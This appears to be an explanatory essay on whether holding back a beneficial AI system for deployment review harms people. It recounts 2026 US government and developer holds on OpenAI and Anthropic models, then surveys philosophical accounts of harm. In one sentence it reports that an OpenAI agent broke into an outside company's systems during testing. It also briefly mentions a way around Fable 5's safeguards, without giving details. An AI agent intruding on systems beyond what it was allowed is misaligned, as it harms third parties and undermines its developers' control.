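# Does delaying a beneficial AI system for review count as a harm?

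## Who reviews AI systems before release, and how long it takes

Before a company releases a new AI system, its own staff usually test it, and the US government now also tests some of the most capable systems. A *deployment review* is any such check that must finish, or that the developer waits for, before the system is released to the public or to more users. If the system would have helped people, they go without that help during the review. People disagree about whether the delay harms them, whether they only miss a benefit, or whether whoever held the system back has wronged them.

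OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 family of models on 26 June 2026 and, at the US government's request, first opened it only to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that each customer needed government clearance, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback. OpenAI complied but objected in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others who need them, and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, thirteen days after the announcement.

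Officials and company staff spent much of that time on testing and discussions. A source familiar with the matter told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the tests took place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. The White House denied giving clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that once the White House sees a national security risk in a model, the company has no room to refuse, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*,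 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Four kinds of delay

The hold on GPT-5.6 was one of three prominent holds on AI systems in the spring and summer of 2026. Each resulted from a different kind of decision, and a proposal in Congress would add a fourth kind.

A developer can choose to hold back a system, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) treats that date as the start of a marked shift in US policy debate. The model was unusually good at cybersecurity work, including finding software weaknesses that an attacker could use. Anthropic argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) and gave it to a selected group of users. No law or official required this. Anthropic later released for general use Claude Fable 5, which has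 the same underlying capabilities behind stronger safeguards. The *benefit forgone* in a delay is the good the system would have done in that time, minus any good it did through restricted access, which was substantial in this case.

The administration and OpenAI both describe the GPT-5.6 delay of 26 June to 9 July as a government request. The concern was again cybersecurity. Roytburg and Nolan reported that officials wanted to keep cyber capabilities away from criminals and hostile states. OpenAI's tests had put the strongest model, Sol, below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Sol found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested.

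On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were already released. The bar covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and feared that hostile users would exploit it. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other public models shared it, and that it did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (quoted by Kahn). The government then worked with the company on the problem and in late June let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. By 1 July, about nineteen days after the shutdown, Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026,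 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This was a withdrawal, but the models' return had to wait for a review, as a first release might.

No federal law yet requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would. He introduced it on 3 December 2026, in a news release distributed by Targeted News Service, as a way to secure oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the result a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the bill would mainly change the legal basis for delays that already occur. It might also change their length, since a body whose approval is required can hold a system until it gives that approval.

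These cases differ in who decides and in whether users already have the system, and some moral views give weight to both differences. The start of the delay is also clearer for Fable 5, because the letter is marked 5:21 pm. Mythos has no comparable starting point, because its developer had never promised to release it and decided not to.

### The executive order of 2 June

When the administration made its two June interventions, it already had a policy on review, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency may designate a model a "covered frontier model".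 Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

The order's 30-day period runs up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, often present it as a window before public release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how much later, so a developer could follow the framework and still keep the public waiting well beyond 30 days.

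The arrangement is a form of *staged access*, in which a limited group gets a model before everyone else does. It gives some defenders early access, and another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whether staged access lowers expected harm depends on what the early users can fix before the general release.

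An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, describes the cut to 30 days as the one significant change in the signed text. Trump had been due to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but dropped it, reportedly after speaking with David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. The 30-day window came out of a dispute among three groups. Sacks favoured lighter oversight, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter restrictions, and a group around the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary wanted roughly what the order now contains.

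The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the draft's 90-day review mandatory, while LaCasse calls it voluntary. LaCasse is probably correct, because Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. That description would be odd if a mandatory review had been removed between the leak and the signing.

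Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation under the order, JURIST reported. Other critics objected that the government had too much power and used it informally. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before turning against its recent decisions, as saying that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Both complaints can be true, since a developer may be free to skip review in principle but unable to do so in practice. Events in June give some support to both points. The framework did not yet exist when the government made its request to OpenAI, and the action against Anthropic rested on export law, which the Office of Rep. Lieu later described as an awkward fit.

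### What has changed since June

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials went through it with the companies on 4 August. They planned to exempt "open" models, whose weights anyone can download and run, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Any waiting under the framework would therefore fall only on users of closed models. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can judge how long a federal review is supposed to last only from the order's 30 days and two or three cases.

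At the end of September the White House and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on commitments centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. On 3 December the signatories accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor may well slow a release down, but the commitments require monitoring and do not set a waiting period.

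Congress has moved toward binding rules but has not passed any. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. As of 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would make approval the default condition of release. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he announced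 the September commitments, so a statutory time limit for review is not close.

The truce of 1 July returned access to both models to what it had been in early June. The general public could use Fable 5 again. Mythos 5 was again available only to selected users, because Anthropic's own, older restriction still applied after the government lifted its order.

### Worse off, harmed, wronged

OpenAI's complaint about its thirteen-day delay combines three questions that need separate answers. Suppose a security officer at a rural hospital, who is not on the list of approved customers, would have found a flaw in the hospital's systems on 30 June if she had GPT-5.6. Without it, an attacker gets in on 5 July.

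Whether anyone is worse off because of the delay is a question of fact, answered by comparing the hospital's actual July with the July it would have had under immediate release. The officer already had older models that might have found the flaw, and immediate release would have given attackers the new model on the same day as her. Similarly, the less powerful Claude models stayed available during the Anthropic shutdown, so a typical user lost only the difference between two models. Some people are worse off for a delay, most hardly notice it, and some are better off because it prevented an attack on them, though they usually won't know it.

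Two people can agree on all the facts about the two Julys, down to every date and log file in the hospital's case, and still disagree about whether she was harmed if she is worse off. On one view, harm is simply being worse off than she would otherwise have been. On another, she has failed to receive a benefit, which is different from being harmed and usually less serious.

A delay can harm people without being wrong. Closing a road for repairs may seriously harm some drivers, and the highway authority may still have acted well. A decision can also wrong someone without leaving her worse off, for instance by being arbitrary or by singling her out. Much of the criticism of the June interventions is of this second kind. Critics whose warnings Roytburg and Nolan summarise say that an informal system without published criteria or any appeal lets officials choose who reaches the market. Anthropic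 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That objection would stand even if no customer had missed Fable 5. OpenAI's remark about tools and cyber defenders is a claim about who is worse off, and it would take much more argument to show that somebody did wrong.

### Beneficial when, and according to whom

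The phrase "a beneficial AI system" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean a system that turned out to do more good than harm, or one that could be expected to, given the evidence available during the review.

On 26 June, the evidence on GPT-5.6 was favourable but incomplete. OpenAI expected "substantial benefit for legitimate defensive work" and had used very large amounts of computing to attack its own safeguards. It also conceded that test thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. A reviewer that day would have had to weigh those two statements without knowing what would happen in July.

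By early August OpenAI had reportedly confirmed that one of its AI agents had broken into an outside company's systems during testing. The Office of Rep. Lieu names the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and the target as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows how much about a system can come to light only after the decision to release it. It does not show that the model did more harm than good, and plenty of users were delighted with it. If Altman's "many changes" were substantial, the model that reached the public on 9 July was not quite the one the government had asked OpenAI to hold back, so its good record since then is weak evidence about what an unrestricted release on 26 June would have done.

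The two senses of "beneficial" matter for different questions. Hindsight is the right standard for judging whether the hospital's officer is worse off, because that depends on what would have happened without the delay. Whether the reviewer acted wrongly depends at least largely on what the reviewer could have known at the time. If a doctor delays an operation for a test that comes back clear, the patient loses a week, but that doesn't mean the doctor made a mistake.

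Suppose ten systems look equally promising at review, but nine would prove harmless and useful while the tenth would do serious damage. Reviewing all ten delays nine systems that are beneficial in hindsight, and their users can later point to a good product they had to wait for, even though nobody could have told those nine from the tenth during the review.

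## The view that delay harms those who would have benefited

The simplest argument that delay is a harm rests on the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By that definition, a delay that left the hospital's security officer worse off also harmed her. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) argues against this account but concedes that no rival has as much support in the current literature. The philosophers who dispute it mostly use invented cases about golf clubs, hats and heart attacks, but their arguments apply fairly easily to AI review.

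### A diagnosis two weeks late

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account formally. Let e be an event and S a person. A *possible world* is a complete way that things could have gone, and the closest world without e is the one most similar to the actual world among those where e does not happen. Then, in symbols:

e is overall harmful for S if and only if W(S, closest world without e) > W(S, actual world)

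Here W stands for how well S's life goes on the whole.

Suppose a hospital has bought an AI tool to read chest scans and plans to start using it on 1 March. On 28 February a regulator orders a two-week hold while it checks the tool. A woman has a scan on 1 March, and the radiologist misses a small tumour. The hospital starts using the tool on 15 March, runs it over recent scans and finds the tumour that day.

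To apply the account, one first picks an event, and the regulator's order is the obvious choice. The closest world without the order matches the actual world up to 28 February, after which the hospital starts using the tool as planned, the tool flags the scan, and the woman's doctor acts on it. One then compares her whole life in the two worlds, not just March. If treatment two weeks earlier would have spared her a second operation, the order harmed her by as much as that operation and its effects set her back. If the tumour grew so slowly that two weeks made no difference, the order did not harm her. If the checks turned up a fault that would have led her doctor to the wrong treatment, the order benefited her.

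This calculation does not depend on the regulator's motives or legal powers, or on whether the patient ever learns that the tool existed.

Hanna distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient pro tanto, because the surgeon has to cut her open, but benefits her overall. A delay can likewise deprive someone of two weeks of treatment and still leave her better off overall.

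The account's best support comes from death. A sudden, painless death only takes away the good years a person would have had, yet most people think it harms her. Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, says the counterfactual account is uniquely able to handle this kind of harm. The patient's loss is partly of the same kind, since the order kept something good from her. Anyone who says that keeping something good from a person can never harm her needs another explanation of why death is a harm.

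The account also treats human and natural causes alike. Ben Bradley, a philosopher who ultimately rejects it, agrees on this point. In a passage that Hanna quotes, he says that a boulder harms the person it lands on in the same way whether it fell or somebody pushed it. If a flood at a data centre had delayed the scan-reading tool by two weeks, few people would hesitate to say that the flood had harmed the patient, and her tumour grows just as much when a regulator causes the delay.

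### Golf clubs and stolen medicine

Bradley's main objection to the counterfactual account uses the example of a gift. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so on the counterfactual account Batman harms Robin. Bradley finds this implausible: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person." Philosophers call this the *omission problem*. If Bradley is right, it is also doubtful that the regulator's order harmed the patient, because it too left her without something that would have done her good. Bradley thinks this problem and another about preemption are so serious that he would drop the concept of harm from moral thinking altogether.

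Hanna replies that preventing a benefit can harm someone, and gives a case with higher stakes. A thief steals medicine that is being brought to a woman who will die without it, and she dies. The thief did not make her ill or touch her, and she would have lived if he had stayed at home. It is very hard to deny that he harmed her.

Hanna then applies this to the golf clubs. The Joker harms Robin, if only a little, by preventing him from getting the clubs. But the Joker's persuasion affects Robin only through Batman's change of mind, so if the change of mind didn't harm Robin, neither did the persuasion. Batman therefore harms Robin too. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they moralise harm. They are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong or badly meant, and Batman did nothing wrong.

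The delayed tool closely resembles the stolen medicine, because the hospital had paid for the tool and set a date for it, and the regulator's order stopped a benefit that was about to arrive. The regulator, unlike the thief, had a good reason, and it may also matter who had a claim to what was withheld, but on the counterfactual account neither point changes whether the patient was worse off. Hanna's argument about Batman and the Joker also applies to the thirteen-day hold on GPT-5.6. Officials requested the hold and OpenAI carried it out, so if either harmed the customers who had to wait, both did.

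Some losses may be too small to count as harms. Hanna suggests that anyone who cannot believe that the Joker harms Robin could count an event as a harm only if it makes a person worse off by at least a certain amount. Any sensible threshold would exclude most people who waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6 with an older model at hand, but not the cancer patient.

A harder worry is that the account implies that everyone constantly harms everyone else by not giving away what they own. Hanna answers that it applies only to events, and that a gift nobody makes is not obviously an event. Even a decision not to give may be harmless. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) describe Clark, who wonders for no particular reason whether to give Jimmy $50 and decides against it. Without that decision, Clark might well have gone on dithering or forgotten about it, and Jimmy still wouldn't have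 the $50. The golf clubs case is different because Batman already meant to give them.

On the counterfactual account, whether a delay harms anyone depends heavily on what the developer had planned. OpenAI's customers would probably have had GPT-5.6 sooner without the government's request. But Anthropic had not promised a general release of Mythos Preview, and if it hadn't decided to hold the model back, it might have released it or might still have been deciding in May. It is therefore unclear on this account whether Anthropic's decision harmed anyone, which is awkward for people who regard it as the clearest case of a developer keeping a useful system from the public.

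De Villiers-Botha takes the point about events further. If Batman thinks of giving Robin $100 and decides against it, there is at least an event that might count as a harm. If the idea never occurs to him, there is no such event, so the less regard a person has for others, the fewer harms he can commit. In her stronger example, Robin is drowning and Batman walks past without thinking to help. Hanna's reply implies that Batman does Robin no harm in this case either.

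Review offices can behave like that Batman. One agency studies the scan-reading tool and decides to hold it for two weeks. Another leaves the file in a tray for two weeks without anyone thinking about it. It would be absurd if only the conscientious agency could harm the patient. A defender of the account can point to an earlier event, such as the adoption of the rule that no hospital may use a tool until the agency approves it. Without that rule the hospital would have started using the tool on 1 March, so adopting the rule harmed her. This reply works where approval is compulsory. Where the developer is waiting for an answer only out of courtesy, the event that harmed the patient would have to be the developer's decision to wait, and the negligent agency would not have harmed her.

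Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts the verdict on Batman with less hedging. He argues that the disputed cases are cases of what he calls preventive harm, and that we can explain away the feeling that no harm has occurred. If anything is preventive harm, the order against the scan-reading tool is. Purves disagrees with both Feit and Hanna but finds Feit's version of the argument more convincing. The drawback of Feit's version is that the patient and Robin then suffer the same kind of harm and differ only in how much they lose.

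### Attempts to narrow the account

Other philosophers have tried to keep a comparative account of harm without concluding that Batman harms Robin. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem appeals to how close the better outcome was to happening. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. People assume that Archie was never very likely to hand it over, so the outcome in which Jughead has the hat seems remote, and they see only a failure to benefit him. They see a harm when the better outcome was close and somebody had to intervene to stop it.

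Hanna accepts this for a selfish Archie but points out that the details can change the verdict. If Archie fully intended to give Jughead the hat and changed his mind only because a fashion critic mocked it, the world in which he ignores the critic and hands it over is close to the actual one. His change of mind therefore harms Jughead.

The hold on the scan-reading tool is plainly a harm by Klocksiem's test, since the patient would have had an early diagnosis but for the order. But suppose approval had been compulsory for twenty years. No tool would reach any hospital until an official had signed for it, so a world with the tool in use on 1 March would be more distant, and somebody would have to act to bring it about. The same two-week delay would look like a failure to benefit. A review system would therefore seem to do less harm the longer it had been in place, even though the patients'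 tumours would grow just as fast. Klocksiem's test is better at explaining people's reactions than at identifying harm. It can explain, for instance, why the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 caused an outcry that a routine queue would not. Purves reads it that way too, noting that Klocksiem denies any deep difference between harming and failing to benefit.

Klocksiem tried a different solution in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). He separated whether a harm occurs from whether anyone inflicts it. Robin suffers a harm when he loses the clubs, but Batman does not inflict it, because he neither contributed actively and significantly to it nor broke a moral obligation. Many reviewers would like to describe the delays from their own work this way, as real harms to patients that nobody inflicted.

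Carlson and colleagues argue that this position is unstable, because a person who does something that is a harm to someone harms him, just as a person who gives someone a kick kicks him. They also show that Klocksiem needs "negative events", such as Robin's not being happy to a certain degree, to say what Robin's basic harm consists in. If such events exist, a person suffers a harm every time she misses any benefit. This second objection has less force for the cancer patient, who suffers positive events such as pain and an extra operation, but the first applies to her fully.

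Klocksiem's scheme has a further drawback for critics of a delay. He counts a person as doing harm if she either contributes significantly to causing it or fails in a duty to prevent it. He leaves open what makes a contribution significant, so it is unclear whether a regulator that blocks a tool contributes significantly to the growth of a tumour. If it does not, critics must show that the regulator broke a duty before they can say it did harm, so they cannot use the claim that it did harm to argue that it broke a duty.

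Purves narrows the account so that an event harms a person only if she would have been better off without it and it makes her as well or badly off as she is, rather than merely allowing her to be so. The Joker makes Robin worse off when he takes the clubs from Robin's porch, but Batman only allows Robin to be worse off when he carries the clubs back to his own garage. Applied to AI, this separates a government that stops a company's tool from a developer that keeps its own tool back, even if the patient waits two weeks in both cases. Purves can therefore count the government's order as a harm while denying that most decisions not to release a product are harms.

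Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg replied with a case that they and Carlson later used against Klocksiem as well. Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, and Robin is delighted. If Batman had not given him that set, he would have given him the better one. The gift makes Robin as well off as he is, but he would have been better off without it, so by Purves's definition it harms him. If Batman had kept both sets, which would have been less generous, the definition would count that only as a failure to benefit Robin.

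The same thing can happen with *staged access* or with a restricted version of a system. Suppose the developer of the scan-reading tool would have given the hospital the full version on 1 March, but instead supplies a cautious version that catches most tumours, including the patient's, and gives her doctor less detail. The cautious version saves her two weeks and probably an operation. On Purves's definition it harms her, whereas withholding both versions for a month would have harmed nobody. A theory of harm with that result would be a poor guide for reviewers, who often have to choose between partial release and none. On the unmodified counterfactual account, supplying the cautious version is also a harm, but withholding both versions is a greater one.

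### Whether she would have been better off

All these views assume there is a fact about what would have happened without the delay. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, disagrees. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), he argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off had the harmful event not occurred. He considers this objection more decisive than earlier ones, which he thinks have limited force because they concern special cases rather than standard ones.

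Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, had raised a similar problem based on physics. If physical processes involve real chance, then on the standard theory of counterfactuals the value of any event for a person is indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They present a dilemma in which we must either accept this indeterminacy or adopt a theory that lets us ignore untypical ways things might have gone.

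Even without the order, chance might have kept the patient from benefiting. A technician might have forgotten to load her scan, or her doctor might have distrusted a tool on its first day. But this objection doesn't especially support the view that delay only withholds a benefit, because it applies equally to punches and poisonings, and nobody concludes from it that punches are harmless.

Hanna offers a partial reply. He grants in a note that there may be no truth about what a free person would have done, but says there can still be a truth about what she would *probably* have done. An act can then be probably harmful. Suppose the hospital scans a thousand people during the two-week hold, and the tool would be expected to find ten tumours that radiologists miss. We can be confident that the hold left some of the ten worse off, but unsure about any particular one of them. That is enough for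 a regulator choosing between a long review and a short one, but it may not be enough for a patient seeking compensation, who has to show that the delay made a difference in her own case.

### If someone else would have held the tool back

The counterfactual account gives its most troubling result when several parties are each ready to cause the same delay. Suppose the hospital's safety committee had decided to wait until 15 March if the regulator did not order a hold. Without the regulator's order, the patient would still have been diagnosed on the same day, so on this account the order did not harm her. The committee's unused plan did not harm her either, because the order would have caused the same delay without it. The account therefore implies that neither party harmed her, even though she lost two weeks.

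In Bradley's example of the *preemption problem*, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. On the counterfactual account, the heart attack did him no overall harm, assuming it hurt no more than the cannonball would have.

A milder form of the problem occurred in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Mythos 5 shut off. Anthropic was already withholding the model from the general public, so ordinary users could not have used it that month even without the order. By the counterfactual test, the order harmed some of the selected users who lost access, but no one else.

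Hanna thinks the result is correct as far as it goes. On his view, the heart attack harms Batman pro tanto because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. He draws on Feit's idea of plural harm, that several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. Likewise, the order and the committee's plan together harmed the patient. Hanna also appeals to what the patient would have reason to care about. If she knew about the committee, she would have every reason to wish that both it and the regulator had stood aside, but no reason to wish that the regulator alone had.

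Counting a review as harmful only if patients would have been treated sooner without it is sensible for practical decisions. Abolishing one of two overlapping reviews doesn't help patients if the other lasts as long, so an estimate of the harm a review does should check for overlap. The view is less satisfying as an account of responsibility. Each reviewer can truthfully tell a patient that she would have waited just as long without its review, and a system with enough reviewers could delay everything without any of them ever counting as doing overall harm.

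The problem gets worse when the same agent is responsible for both delays. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a man called Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil. Without his anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered him instead. On the basic account, the choking therefore benefits Phil. A regulator could exploit the same reasoning if it would have banned the tool for six months had it not ordered a two-week hold. It could argue that the patient should be grateful for the hold because it brought her diagnosis forward from September to March.

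Hanna does not accept this and adds a second principle for free acts. A free act should be compared with the closest world in which the agent does not freely do anything of that type. Acts are of the same type if they share a fundamental intention. Knight's fundamental intention is to hurt Phil, so the right comparison for the choking is a world in which he leaves Phil alone. The hold and the ban are both intended to keep an unchecked tool away from patients, so the right comparison for the hold is immediate release, and the hold harms the patient after all.

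The repair depends on the regulator's motives. If it would have imposed the six-month ban for a different reason, to protect a local competitor, then the hold and the ban no longer share an intention, and the hold counts as a benefit again. Hanna suspects that when intentions diverge like this, the agent usually lacks control over what he would do next. That may be true of Knight, but a regulator can have different reasons for two orders and full control over both. It is also strange for the verdict to depend on motives, since part of the account's appeal was that the patient's loss does not depend on why anyone caused it.

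Purves admits that his own version does not solve the problem of preemption. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces the problem to a habit of judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. A regulator deciding whether to wait might then compare only release and a two-week hold, leaving out the threatened ban. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg largely stop looking for a formula and say that an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being. Few would dispute that, but it does little to settle whether a delay is a harm when somebody else would have caused it anyway.

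Norcross goes further and holds that there is no basic moral fact about whether an act harms a person, only facts about whether it leaves her worse off than a particular alternative would have. On his view, the hold left the patient worse off than release would have and better off than a ban would have, and there is no further fact about harm. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) objects that law and morality often need a definite answer, for example in deciding whether one person has injured another. Norcross's comparisons are probably enough for designing a review system, because the designer can compare all the options. A court hearing the patient's claim would still have to choose which alternative to compare the hold with.

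### How much the harm matters

Even if the order did harm the patient, Hanna's account leaves open whether the regulator should have given it. He uses the account to identify harms, and leaves their moral weight to theories of other things, such as well-being, desert and rights. Suppose Batman meant to give Robin a fortune and then changed his mind. This would do Robin a large harm, in the sense that Robin loses a lot, but Batman might still have no strong reason to give him the money. It would be wrong for the Joker to prevent the gift, at least for his usual reasons, even though Robin would lose the same amount.

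Critics see this as a weakness. Matthew Hanser thinks an account of harm should distinguish kinds of harm that differ in moral importance. Seana Shiffrin objects that reasons not to harm people seem stronger than reasons to benefit them, and that the counterfactual account does not capture this. Hanna replies that some harms may matter less than people suppose, and that the worst harms skew people's judgment because they come to mind first. Feit likewise maintains that his view is compatible with various plausible positions on the moral significance of harm, though *Feit on the normative importance of harm* argues that his defence fails.

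The dispute affects how much opponents of review can conclude from calling a delay a harm. In ordinary moral rules such as "do no harm", the word carries a strong presumption against the act. The counterfactual account counts far more as harm than those rules usually cover, including a lost set of golf clubs. Someone who uses the account to show that a two-week hold harms a patient therefore cannot treat the hold like an assault. She needs a separate argument about how serious the loss is and what the checks were likely to prevent.

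Releasing the tool can also harm people by the same test. If it misreads another patient's scan on 3 March and she has an operation she did not need, the release harmed her, because a hold would have spared her the operation. A regulator that accepts the counterfactual account cannot say that waiting harms nobody. It has to compare the people it would harm by waiting with those it would harm by releasing the tool too early, and it may still have good reason to wait.

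## The view that delay only withholds a benefit

Some people would reject that comparison because they think releasing a faulty tool can harm patients, whereas holding back a good one only withholds a benefit from them.

### No worse off than before

The woman had no AI reading her scans on 28 February, and she still had none on 1 March. Someone waiting for GPT-5.6 on 27 June still had every tool they had on the 25th. If harm is a change for the worse, the delay does not seem to have harmed either of them.

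Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, defends this idea of harm. He holds that an event harms a person only if it makes one of her interests worse than it was before. This avoids the preemption problem that the counterfactual account faces. Perry discusses an American court case in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. He thinks it obvious that whoever set one of the fires harmed the owner.

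The before-and-after test also gives the answer most people want about Robin's golf clubs. He had none before or after Batman changed his mind, so he only missed a benefit. Zhou (2024) states the test exactly in *What it means for an event to harm*: an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. This is a minority view, and in *What it means to suffer harm* Zhou calls the corresponding account of suffering harm "the most unpopular" one.

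By this test, the two federal interventions of June look quite different. The shutdown of Fable 5 left people who relied on it worse off than before, while the customers who waited for GPT-5.6 did not lose anything they already had.

They may have lost an option, though. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a contestant whom someone detains on the day of the Miss America pageant, which she would have won along with a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before. Perry replies that she lost the option of entering, and that this in itself made her worse off. But Perry is not sure that she suffers a harm if the organiser cancels the whole pageant for financial reasons. The hospital that had bought the scan-reading tool and set a starting date resembles the detained contestant. A member of the public hoping for a release that no company had promised is more like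 the contestant whose pageant was cancelled.

The best reply to the baseline argument is that patients' conditions change while they wait. The woman's tumour grew between 1 and 15 March, so she was worse off on the second date, which counts as a worsening under the before-and-after test. A defender can answer that the tumour, not the regulator, caused this. Perry and Zhou can both give this answer because they require the event to cause the worsening, but the argument then rests on a claim about causes rather than on the baseline.

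In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman explains why a before-and-after comparison goes wrong. If a treatment slows a patient's disease without stopping it, he is worse off after the treatment than before, yet it plainly helped him. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors such as the disease constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. Applying this to the two-week hold means comparing patients who have the tool with patients who don't, which is the counterfactual comparison Perry wanted to avoid.

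Perry has difficulty with cases in which someone prevents a sick man from recovering. The man is as ill afterwards as before, but most people would say he has been harmed. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the body has a natural potential to heal and that blocking it counts as a worsening. This suggestion doesn't cover a patient who needs software to find her tumour. Perry says that if a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition less than she should have, and he would not have got better on his own, she has only failed to benefit him. Perry would probably say the same about delaying the software. His position is consistent, but it makes harm depend on whether a cure comes from inside the body, which a sick person has little reason to care about.

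A more promising version, from Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), keeps the before-and-after test and adds a second way of suffering harm. On this account, a person suffers harm if her well-being is lower than it was, or if she is in a bad state, whatever the cause. Suppose Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain. Bob suffers harm, and more of it the longer he waits. If Ann instead stops the driver who is bringing Bob's Christmas present, he merely fails to receive a benefit. Unruh treats whether Ann has *harmed* Bob as a separate question, though she finds it plausible that Ann has in the ambulance case.

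The baseline argument works well for ordinary users of a general chatbot, since for most people who waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6, the delay only withheld an extra benefit. It works badly for anyone already ill or in danger, such as the cancer patient, who needed help to avoid getting worse. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* responds to the objections that Unruh's account finds harm where a temporary benefit merely ends and that it misses the harm of death. The first objection would matter for trial access, since a customer who enjoys a model for a week and then loses it is worse off than she was during the trial, but hardly worse off than if she had never had it.

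### Choosing the default

Another way to set the baseline is to ask what would normally happen, or what a person was owed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, built this into a formula meant for AI systems that make decisions. They start from the counterfactual account but compare an action with a chosen *default action*, which need not be doing nothing. For a medicine the default might be a placebo. For a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. For outcomes that one can list, the formula is:

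h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y under ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x is the context, y is the outcome, ā is the default action, and U is how good the result is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Cases where the default would have been no better count as zero.

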